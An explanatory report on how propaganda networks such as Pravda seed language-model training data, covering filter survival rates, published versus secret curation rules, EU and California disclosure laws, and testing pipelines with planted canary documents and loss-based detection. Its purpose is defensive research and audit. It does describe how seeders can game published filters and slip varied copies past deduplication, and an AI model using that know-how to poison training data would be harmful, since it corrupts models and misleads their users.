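The developer's largest loss can be the text that filtering discards, though that text has no market price. In Zhang and colleagues' raw sample, DCLM's pipeline kept only 0.2% of pages, or about 0.7% of the English ones. If Pravda's articles passed at the same rates as other English pages, about 12,000 of the 40,000 in Common Crawl would survive FineWeb's pipeline and fewer than 300 would survive DCLM's. The DCLM figure is very rough because it depends on three or four pages in the sample. This fortyfold reduction compared with FineWeb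 would apply equally to propaganda and honest text, so the seeded share of the corpus would stay the same and the developer would have less reliable text to set against it.

### Looking for a chokepoint

Research on email spam suggests another approach, which is to make seeding more expensive. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated a network of hijacked computers and found that almost 350 million messages advertising a pharmacy led to 28 sales, worth about $2,700. Hiring someone to send that many messages would have cost more than $25,000, so the business made sense only for people who could send spam for far less, and even a modest increase in their costs might have ended it.

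In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that was hardest to replace. They followed links in spam to the shops behind them and bought goods to see who processed the payments. Spammers could easily replace domains and servers, but three banks handled payments for 95% of the goods advertised in the spam they studied. A chokepoint like this can matter more than a better filter, because a seller can't make up for losing a bank by sending more messages.

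Seeding has no exact equivalent, because the money comes from a sponsor instead of the audience. Targeting hosting companies has limited effect, because seeders can replace servers as easily as spammers could, and suspending a site doesn't remove its pages from Common Crawl. This is true even when many sites share an IP address, as Baker and Bengani found for almost all of 42 Russian-run sites.

Other routes are easier to block at a single point. Most pages with comments use WordPress, so changing its default settings to require an account or limit how fast people can post, for example, could protect many sites at once. Graf and colleagues suggest measures of this kind. Every site that uses Poison Fountain relays text from one service, whose developer released 11 new versions between February and June 2026. Each version took effect on all these sites immediately, but the poisoning would also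 stop on all of them if the service closed. Common Crawl could label exposed networks once for everyone who builds a corpus from its archive, although companies with their own crawlers would need to adopt the labels separately.

The material the Pravda network copies is probably the best signal for detecting it. The operator can replace any domain, server or account code, but a network that exists to spread Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels can't stop republishing them. A developer could archive those sources and search the corpus for the same stories in any language and on any site, including sites the operator doesn't own. This would wrongly flag newspapers that quote Russian officials, so the developer would also need to check whether a page contains original reporting. Nobody has published a test of this approach on a training corpus.

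## Publishing the curation pipeline or keeping it secret

Dolma 3, DCLM and FineWeb publish their sources, filters and cutoffs, so a seeder can run a draft page through the same steps and revise it until it passes before publishing it. Closed developers reveal far less. In a transparency report on Stanford University's website, Anthropic names broad kinds of training data, such as data from paid contractors and from users who have opted in, and describes which pages its crawler avoids. Someone outside the company could not tell from this whether its filters would stop the Pravda network.

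### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers settled a similar dispute in favour of openness. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. An army can't hide a system that thousands of people use, but it can change a key quickly. An open design also lets outsiders find weaknesses before an enemy does.

Knowing how a modern cipher works doesn't help anyone guess its key, but a filter usually has nothing that works like a key. A seeder who knows that a filter looks for a particular browser-tab icon only has to change the icon. Cutoffs and lists of trusted sites are the closest equivalents to a key, but both work poorly as one. A seeder can estimate a cutoff, for example, by checking which pages got into a published corpus.

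A secret list of trusted sites can leak. Business Insider (2025) obtained a spreadsheet in which Surge AI, a contractor, told gig workers which websites to use when fine-tuning Anthropic's models. Workers could use more than 120 sites, including Bloomberg and Harvard University, but not others, such as *The New York Times* and Reddit. Anthropic said it had not known about the spreadsheet. A developer can't replace a leaked list as easily as a cryptographic key, because the number of reputable sites is limited.

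### Choosing a rule that people will game

Strategic classification is the theory of how to choose a rule when people will change their behaviour to satisfy it. *Strategic Classification* (2015) describes a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants. Contestant sees the rule and alters itself to look better if acceptance is worth the effort. Jury wants to judge Contestant's original qualities, so it has to account for gaming when choosing the rule.

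Suppose a developer accepts sites with a high enough reputation score. Five honest sites score 55, 65, 75, 85 and 95, and five seeding sites score 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45. Owners can raise a site's score by buying links at $20 a point, and acceptance is worth $600 to them, so no owner will buy more than 30 points.

| Cutoff | Who buys links | Honest sites accepted | Seeding sites accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
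| 50 | Nobody | 5 | 0 |
| 50, published | Seeders | 5 | 3 |
| 80, published | Seeders and honest owners | 5 | 0 |
| 80, published | Seeders | 2 | 0 |
| 60, secret | Seeders who guess 50 | 4 | 0 |
| 60, published | Seeders | 4 | 2 |

If honest owners also buy links, a published cutoff of 80 sorts the sites perfectly, because every honest site can reach 80 and no seeding site can. But a local newspaper has no reason to buy links to get into a training corpus. If only the seeders respond, the same cutoff excludes three of the five honest sites, and secrecy does better as long as the seeders guess the cutoff wrong.

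Hiding a rule may not keep people guessing wrong for long. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) argues that people try to learn an organisation's hidden rule and game it anyway. It also questions the assumption that a rule designed for well-informed people will work on people who are guessing. For example, an honest owner who thought the cutoff was 70 would pay for too few points and miss the real cutoff of 80.

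### What open data reveals, and to whom

Outsiders could trace Chinese state-scripted news in CulturaX and Pravda articles in Common Crawl only because both collections are public. Li and colleagues built their collection of state-media articles by matching the web address of every page in FineWeb and FineWeb2 against a list of outlets. Zhang and colleagues traced the Nepenthes page in FineWeb to Common Crawl's copy by matching the timestamps to the second. Outsiders can't make these checks on a corpus that its developer keeps private.

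Most of these audits needed the text and its web addresses but not the filters' cutoffs. A developer could therefore publish a corpus, or just the number of pages from each host, without publishing every filtering rule. Zhang and colleagues, however, needed the rules to reproduce FineWeb's pipeline and predict how many tarpit pages would pass its filters.

The usual argument for secrecy is that publishing rules makes them easier to game. Search engines publish their spam policies but keep the details of their ranking methods private. Their example is weak evidence that secrecy works, since spammers keep finding ways to manipulate the rankings, and there is no similar search engine with a public ranking method to compare them with.

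Researchers' tests give mixed results on whether knowing the rules helps a seeder. Kumar and Sahaym's detector failed against attackers who knew the rules, and FineWeb's punctuation rule would be easy to exploit for anyone who knew it, but rewording barely helped Graf's planted comments get past Dolma 3's filters. These tests don't measure how often real seeders exploit published rules.

Hiding today's filters would probably do little to prevent seeding, because seeders don't need to study filters that wouldn't stop their text anyway. Zhang and colleagues report that text from published poisoning attacks passes the public pipelines at nearly the same rate as clean text of the same kind. Secrecy would matter more for a filter that can detect campaigns, especially if it relies on something a seeder can easily change.

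### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The summary covers every stage of training but not text that a chatbot retrieves to answer a question. Developers must name each public dataset that supplies more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images. They must also list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by amount of content. Small companies can instead list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

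A complete list could help people investigating seeding. A domain with tens of thousands of articles would probably be in the top 10%. The list leaves out subdomains, so most of the Pravda network would appear as the single entry news-pravda.com. But the list covers only pages collected by the developer's own crawler. If the same pages came through Common Crawl, the developer would only have to name Common Crawl.

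The template lets developers keep almost all details of their filters secret. The Commission says it deliberately kept exactly how developers curate data confidential. Developers must describe in general terms how they remove illegal content, but not how they select data for other reasons. Most propaganda is legal, so they don't have to explain how they filter most of it.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. The Commission could enforce it from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

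Developers were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). None identified the websites the developer had crawled, and most of those that mentioned Common Crawl didn't specify which release the developer had used. Without knowing the release, an auditor can't look up which pages the developer started from.

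Later in the year, the AI Accountability Lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, included 80 summaries and listed 46 models without one. The best grades went to small developers with open data, such as the French company Pleias. OpenAI's recent models received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

For example, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists kinds of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals", where the template calls for domain names. OpenAI may have had some room to interpret the rule. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, warned that the Commission had not made clear how to measure the top 10%, which could encourage companies to disclose less. But under any reading of the template, a list of categories is not a list of domain names.

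OpenAI does disclose one list that it uses as a signal when deciding which sites to exclude, the US Trade Representative's list of piracy markets. It could also name a list of exposed propaganda networks. The networks' operators would learn little, since they already know that investigators have exposed them.

California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a "high-level" summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners and whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). That last topic is closer to curation than anything in the EU's template, but a developer can probably satisfy it by saying that it filtered for quality. The law doesn't define "high-level" and has no provisions on trade secrets (Crowell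 & Moring, *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, 2025). The first filings by OpenAI and Anthropic were broad and gave no details of particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

Elon Musk's xAI is challenging the law as compelled speech and argues that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November but had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in force.

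Neither law requires developers to disclose enough for a seeder to learn how to pass a filter or for the public to judge one, so developers still have to decide how much more to reveal.

### Between openness and secrecy

A developer can safely publish the checks that are hard to evade. For example, it can announce that it searches for translated Russian state-media stories, because the Pravda network can't stop republishing them. It should keep private the icons and account codes that currently identify a network, since those are easy to change. This partly follows Kerckhoffs's principle, because the main defence still works after the seeder has read about it.

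A random choice is the closest thing a filter has to a secret key. In the example above, suppose the developer draws a cutoff of 50, 60, 70 or 80 at random for each site after the crawl is finished. Buying links is then a gamble that is worthwhile only for the seeding site with a score of 45, whose best choice is to buy five points and hope for a cutoff of 50. Even if everyone knows the method, the developer accepts an average of 3.5 honest sites and 0.25 seeding sites, compared with four honest sites and two seeding sites under a fixed, published cutoff of 60.

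The gamble deters only seeders who care about the price. If acceptance were worth $2,000, all five seeding sites would pay to reach 80.

The developer must also decide whether to reveal the draws in advance. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) proves that revealing them can help when applicants respond predictably to a rule, but notes that hiding them works better against an outright adversary. Seeders are closer to adversaries, so the developer should draw after the crawl.

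A developer can publish its curation rules after training is over. Outsiders can then find mistakes in time for the next corpus, while seeders learn only the old rules. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies a similar situation, in which people can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. Hiding the current rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ reflects how much weight people still give to old rules. With γ at 0.9, the factor is 10.

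That result is a reason not to assume that delay always helps, but it may not apply to seeding. It is a worst-case result about a decision-maker who benefits when people respond predictably. In the same analysis, part of the advantage of openness also disappears if people with several equally good responses choose the one that harms the decision-maker most.

**Admitting auditors.** Auditors can examine a private filter without revealing it to seeders. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the EU's AI Office can already demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. She argues that access isn't enough, because developers still decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and proposes a public taxonomy of such choices. For seeding, auditors could ask a developer to report its filter's error rates on an agreed set of exposed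 seeding networks and honest sites that resemble them.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The EU's technology commissioner did not mention seeding when describing the subjects of the requests.

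Government sanctions lists already serve as one kind of shared list of networks. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model from the Latvian company Tilde, reports a propaganda filter that covers domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. Sanctions are slow, though. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb 17 months after VIGINUM exposed the Pravda network.

Developers could share their own findings sooner, along with the evidence and dates for each site. Suppose five developers each have an independent 20% chance of identifying a network before training. If they pool their findings in time, each has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of knowing about the network before training. Under the earlier cost model, this raises the expected cost of getting an 88-site network into a corpus from about $52,000 to $127,000. The gain would be smaller in practice, because developers often learn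 about networks from the same public investigations.

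## Testing a pipeline with planted documents

Nobody knows how much seeded text a real crawl contains, so a developer can't tell from the finished corpus what share of that text the filters caught. One way to find out is to add a known number of canary documents, which are harmless, uniquely marked texts that imitate a campaign. The procedure has five steps.

1. Write canary documents with the traits that the filters should recognise.
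2. Choose honest pages that resemble them.
3. Insert the canary documents into the pipeline's input and run both sets through it.
4. Count what remains of each set after every stage.
5. Train a small model on the output and check it for traces of the canary documents.

Canary documents differ from the canary strings in many AI benchmarks, which are unique codes that let developers find the test questions and leave them out of training data. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that these strings work only if developers look for them. The marker in a canary document has to go unnoticed, because if a filter removes the document for its marker, the developer learns nothing about how the filter would handle a real campaign.

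### Writing the canary documents

To imitate a network like Pravda, a developer could invent a town and have forty invented sites report, in different words and several languages, that its mayor has closed the harbour. Each site needs a recent registration date, few links and an icon or account code shared with the others, because reputation scores and network detection rely on these signals. The developer can also put other canary documents in the comment sections of existing pages.

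Random strings are the easiest markers to trace, but testing with them would make rewriting look far more protective against propaganda than it is. Graf's rewriting test showed that paraphrasing drops odd strings but keeps most claims.

Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, used invented facts instead. A language model wrote many different documents about their main example, Heritage Pie, an Argentine dish made with pheasant, okra and papaya. The documents passed an exact-match filter and a near-duplicate filter. They also passed a filter that the team designed to detect planted text by its unusual frequency and wording, which caught both random strings and repeated passages.

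The developer should draw the details at random and keep a list of the unused alternatives, which will be necessary for testing the trained model. With 50 options for each of four details, there are 6.25 million possible pies.

Planted documents also have to match the formatting of real campaign pages. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, full stops alone determined whether most tarpit text got through, so copying the layout of captured campaign pages is safer than guessing.

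### Where to plant them

| Place | What it tests | What it misses | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private copy of the crawl | Extraction and all later filters | Whether the text would have got online and been crawled | None |
| Sandboxed sites, which only the tester can reach | Posting and extraction | Moderators, spam filters and the crawler's choice of pages | None |
| The live web | The whole route | Little, but a result can take months | Misled readers and polluted corpora |

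Graf and colleagues inserted comments into a copy of Common Crawl for their HalfLife estimate. To check that posting works, they set up private WordPress sites with the default settings, which allowed anonymous comments, and confirmed that automated comments appeared in the extracted text. They avoided real sites because live tests could harm users or systems. A reader might have believed the false claims used in one of their experiments, such as that raw pork is safe to eat.

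A sandbox running a default WordPress site has no moderator and no extra protection against bots, so it can't show how many comments real sites would block. It also can't show whether a crawler would find the page in time.

Researchers can plant documents on the live web fairly carefully. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) investigated which crawlers supply which chatbots. The team bought 20 domains with no recent history and filled them with harmless sites about fictional people and companies. The sites gave each visiting program its own version of the details, so a detail in a chatbot's answer pointed to the crawler that had collected it. The university's ethics board exempted the study from review, and the team withheld the sites' addresses.

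Even harmless planted text is hard to withdraw. Of the 18 chatbots that had repeated details from the sites, 12 kept doing so both after the team took sites offline and after it told all crawlers to stay away. Those chatbots were using search, and a page in Common Crawl's archive would last much longer. Any developer who built a corpus from that archive could end up training on the invented facts.

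A developer with its own crawler can avoid most of this by serving the canary pages only to that crawler and showing everyone else a blank page. The server should check the visitor's network address as well as its stated name, since Seiden and colleagues found that several chatbots' crawlers identify themselves as ordinary browsers. This doesn't test text that arrives through Common Crawl, so a private copy is better for that. Nobody should plant comments on other people's sites without the owners' consent.

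### Counting survivors

Suppose 55 of 1,000 canary documents survive. The survival rate is 5.5%, and its margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.055 × 0.945/1,000) = 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 4.1% and 6.9%.

Now suppose the developer adds a filter and wants to know whether it halves the survival rate. If each version of the pipeline gets its own set of documents, the number needed in each set is about

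n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates. The constant 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Survival rate before | After | Documents needed in each set |
|---|---|---|
| 31% (English pages in FineWeb's pipeline) | 15.5% | 110 |
| 5.5% (comments, filters only) | 2.75% | 820 |
| 0.13% (comments, whole route) | 0.065% | 36,000 |

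Testing one stage at a time takes much less effort than testing the whole route. Sending the same documents through the pipeline with and without the added filter also helps. If the filter removes 28 of the 55 documents that the old pipeline let through, it stops an estimated 51% of such documents, give or take 13 percentage points.

These formulas assume that each document's fate is independent of the others', which isn't true of documents in one cluster. If a filter recognises one version of the harbour story, it will probably recognise others, and blocking a host removes all its pages at once. The effective number of documents is

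n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of documents in each cluster and ρ measures how alike their fates are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. With 20 stories in 50 versions each and ρ at 0.1, 1,000 documents are worth only about 170, and the margin of error grows from 1.4 points to 3.4. With 200 stories in five versions each, it would be 1.7.

Small clusters can't test a filter that looks for large ones. A network detector tends to find or miss a whole campaign, so the developer should count campaigns instead of documents. If the detector finds 15 of 20 invented campaigns, its true success rate could plausibly be from 51% to 91%.

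### Honest pages in the same run

A filter that lets few planted documents through isn't necessarily good at detecting campaigns, because it may be removing everything. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the public pipeline that kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code also kept 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code, so it barely distinguished between the two.

A developer can make the same comparison by pairing each canary document with a genuine page of similar age, length, language and subject, and sending both through the pipeline. This example uses 1,000 of each. Its starting figures match the filter pass rates of planted and original comments in Graf's test, and the two added filters are invented.

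| Pipeline | Canary documents left | Honest pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 55 | 72 |
| With filter A | 28 | 69 |
| With filter B | 28 | 37 |

Both filters remove about half the surviving canary documents. Filter A removes 4% of the surviving honest pages, but filter B removes 49%, so it does no better than discarding half the corpus at random.

The honest set usually has to be larger than the planted one, because honest sites so outnumber seeding sites that even a small error rate would flag many of them. The network detector in the earlier example needed a false-positive rate of about 0.05%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector meets that rate, a developer would have to run it on 6,000 honest sites with no false alarms (3/6,000 = 0.05%). The honest set should include the groups most at risk of being wrongly flagged, such as newspaper chains and publishers in small languages.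 The developer should also write refutations of the invented stories and add them to the honest set, to check that a cap on narrative clusters doesn't delete them.

### Looking for traces in a trained model

Methods for finding planted text in a model come mostly from research on copyright, where writers want to prove that a company trained on their work but can't see its corpus. A developer can see its own corpus, so it needs these methods only to learn whether the planted text that survived curation affected the model.

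The test relies on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, add a random string to a set of documents before publication. After training, they compare the model's loss on that string with its loss on random strings they never used:

Z = (loss on the planted string − average loss on unused strings) / standard deviation of the unused losses

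Suppose the planted string has a loss of 5.2, and 999 unused strings average 6.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Z is −4. If none of the unused strings has a loss as low as 5.2, the p-value is 1/1,000, meaning that a model that had never seen the planted string would give it the lowest loss only once in 1,000 tests. The same calculation works for Heritage Pie, with versions from France or Japan as the unused variants.

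The random draw is essential. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) explains that to keep false alarms to 1%, the planted text must rank in the lowest 1% of all the texts the tester could have planted. A developer who tests 200 stories at the usual 5% level should expect about ten false alarms, so a stricter threshold such as Z = −4 is safer.

This method is more sensitive than DFRLab's test of whether a model can complete an article. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models whose training data differed only in certain inserted texts, each included between 1 and 256 times. In one of the larger models, inserted Wikipedia passages were detectable from loss at 4 copies, but from the model's ability to recite them only at 16.

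The number of copies needed varies widely between experiments (an AUC of 0.5 is again no better than guessing).

| Planted text | Model | Copies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long random codes already present in web text | 176 billion parameters, about 366 billion tokens | 90 or more | Reliable detection |
| Invented biographies | 8 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 1 | AUC 0.57 |
| | | 16 | AUC 0.90 |
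| | | 64 | AUC 1.00 |
| 100-token passages, repeated within one book | 1.3 billion parameters, 3 trillion tokens | 100 | AUC 0.64 |
| | | 1,000 | AUC 0.75 |
| Heritage Pie | 7 billion parameters, 100 million extra tokens | 1,000 documents | Z = −5.4 |

The first row is from Wei, Wang and Jia, and the second is from Hubble. The book passages are copyright traps. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues inserted them for *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), and a partner team trained the model. The traps gave the weakest result, although they had the most copies. The model was small for the amount of text it read, and all the copies of a trap were in the same book. Wei, Wang and Jia also found that repeats within one document leave a weaker trace than repeats spread over many. A campaign spread over many sites may therefore leave a stronger trace than the copyright traps did.

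Deduplication can also remove exact repeats. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) made each copy of a trap slightly different. Four evenly spaced changes in 100 tokens were enough to avoid filters that remove identical runs of 50 tokens. Even with 32 changes, the AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. Real campaigns can vary their text in the same way, which is a reason for developers to test with reworded canary documents.

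Heritage Pie comes closest to how a user would encounter a seeded claim. After further training on trivia questions, the model still gave the right details in 76.5% of its answers about the dish. But the planted documents made up at least 0.5% of the extra training text, far more than most campaigns could achieve. No other source contradicted them, so the result is weak evidence about claims that reliable sources dispute.

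Two methods have not yet been shown to work in pretraining. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) guarantees a maximum rate of false alarms without access to a model's internals, but tests only text added during fine-tuning. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports an AUC above 0.86 after complete paraphrasing, but it takes the strength of its markers from earlier studies, so the figure is partly a projection.

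A developer can test several kinds of canary document in one model. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) combined many such experiments in a single pretraining run, and the Hubble team found that its different groups of inserted texts hardly affected one another. The timing of insertion matters more. Texts that the Hubble team inserted only in the first quarter of training left no trace in the finished model, while texts inserted only in the last quarter left a stronger trace than the same texts spread throughout training. If a model shows no trace of the canary documents, they may have come too early in training, or the test may have been too weak to detect so few copies of each text. Counting the canary documents that remain in the corpus after filtering is therefore still the better way to measure the filters.

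### Tuned filters and leaked markers

If engineers adjust a filter until it catches the canary documents, it may learn to recognise the documents' author rather than campaigns in general. A developer can guard against this by having a separate team write the documents, ideally with several language models, and by withholding some invented campaigns until the filter is final, since a campaign the engineers have already seen is no longer a fair test. Pages from networks that investigators exposed after the filter was finished provide a further check, because nobody on either team wrote them.

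A marker also becomes unreliable once it is public. Heritage Pie now appears in a published paper, so a future model could connect it with Argentina without having trained on any planted document. The benchmark *AgentFairBench* (2026) detects leaks by attaching the same marker code to its public files and its private questions. If a model reproduces the code but its developer never had the public files, the private questions have probably leaked. A developer testing a pipeline could give each set of canary documents its own invented names, search the original crawl for those names before inserting the documents, and use the names in only one test.

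Common words and numbers make poor markers even when they stay secret. In the first round of their study, Seiden and colleagues discarded 928 of the 2,325 matches they found in chatbots' answers, mostly because a number could have come from somewhere else. For example, a chatbot that says its knowledge ends in 2024 would match a site where 2024 was a planted detail.
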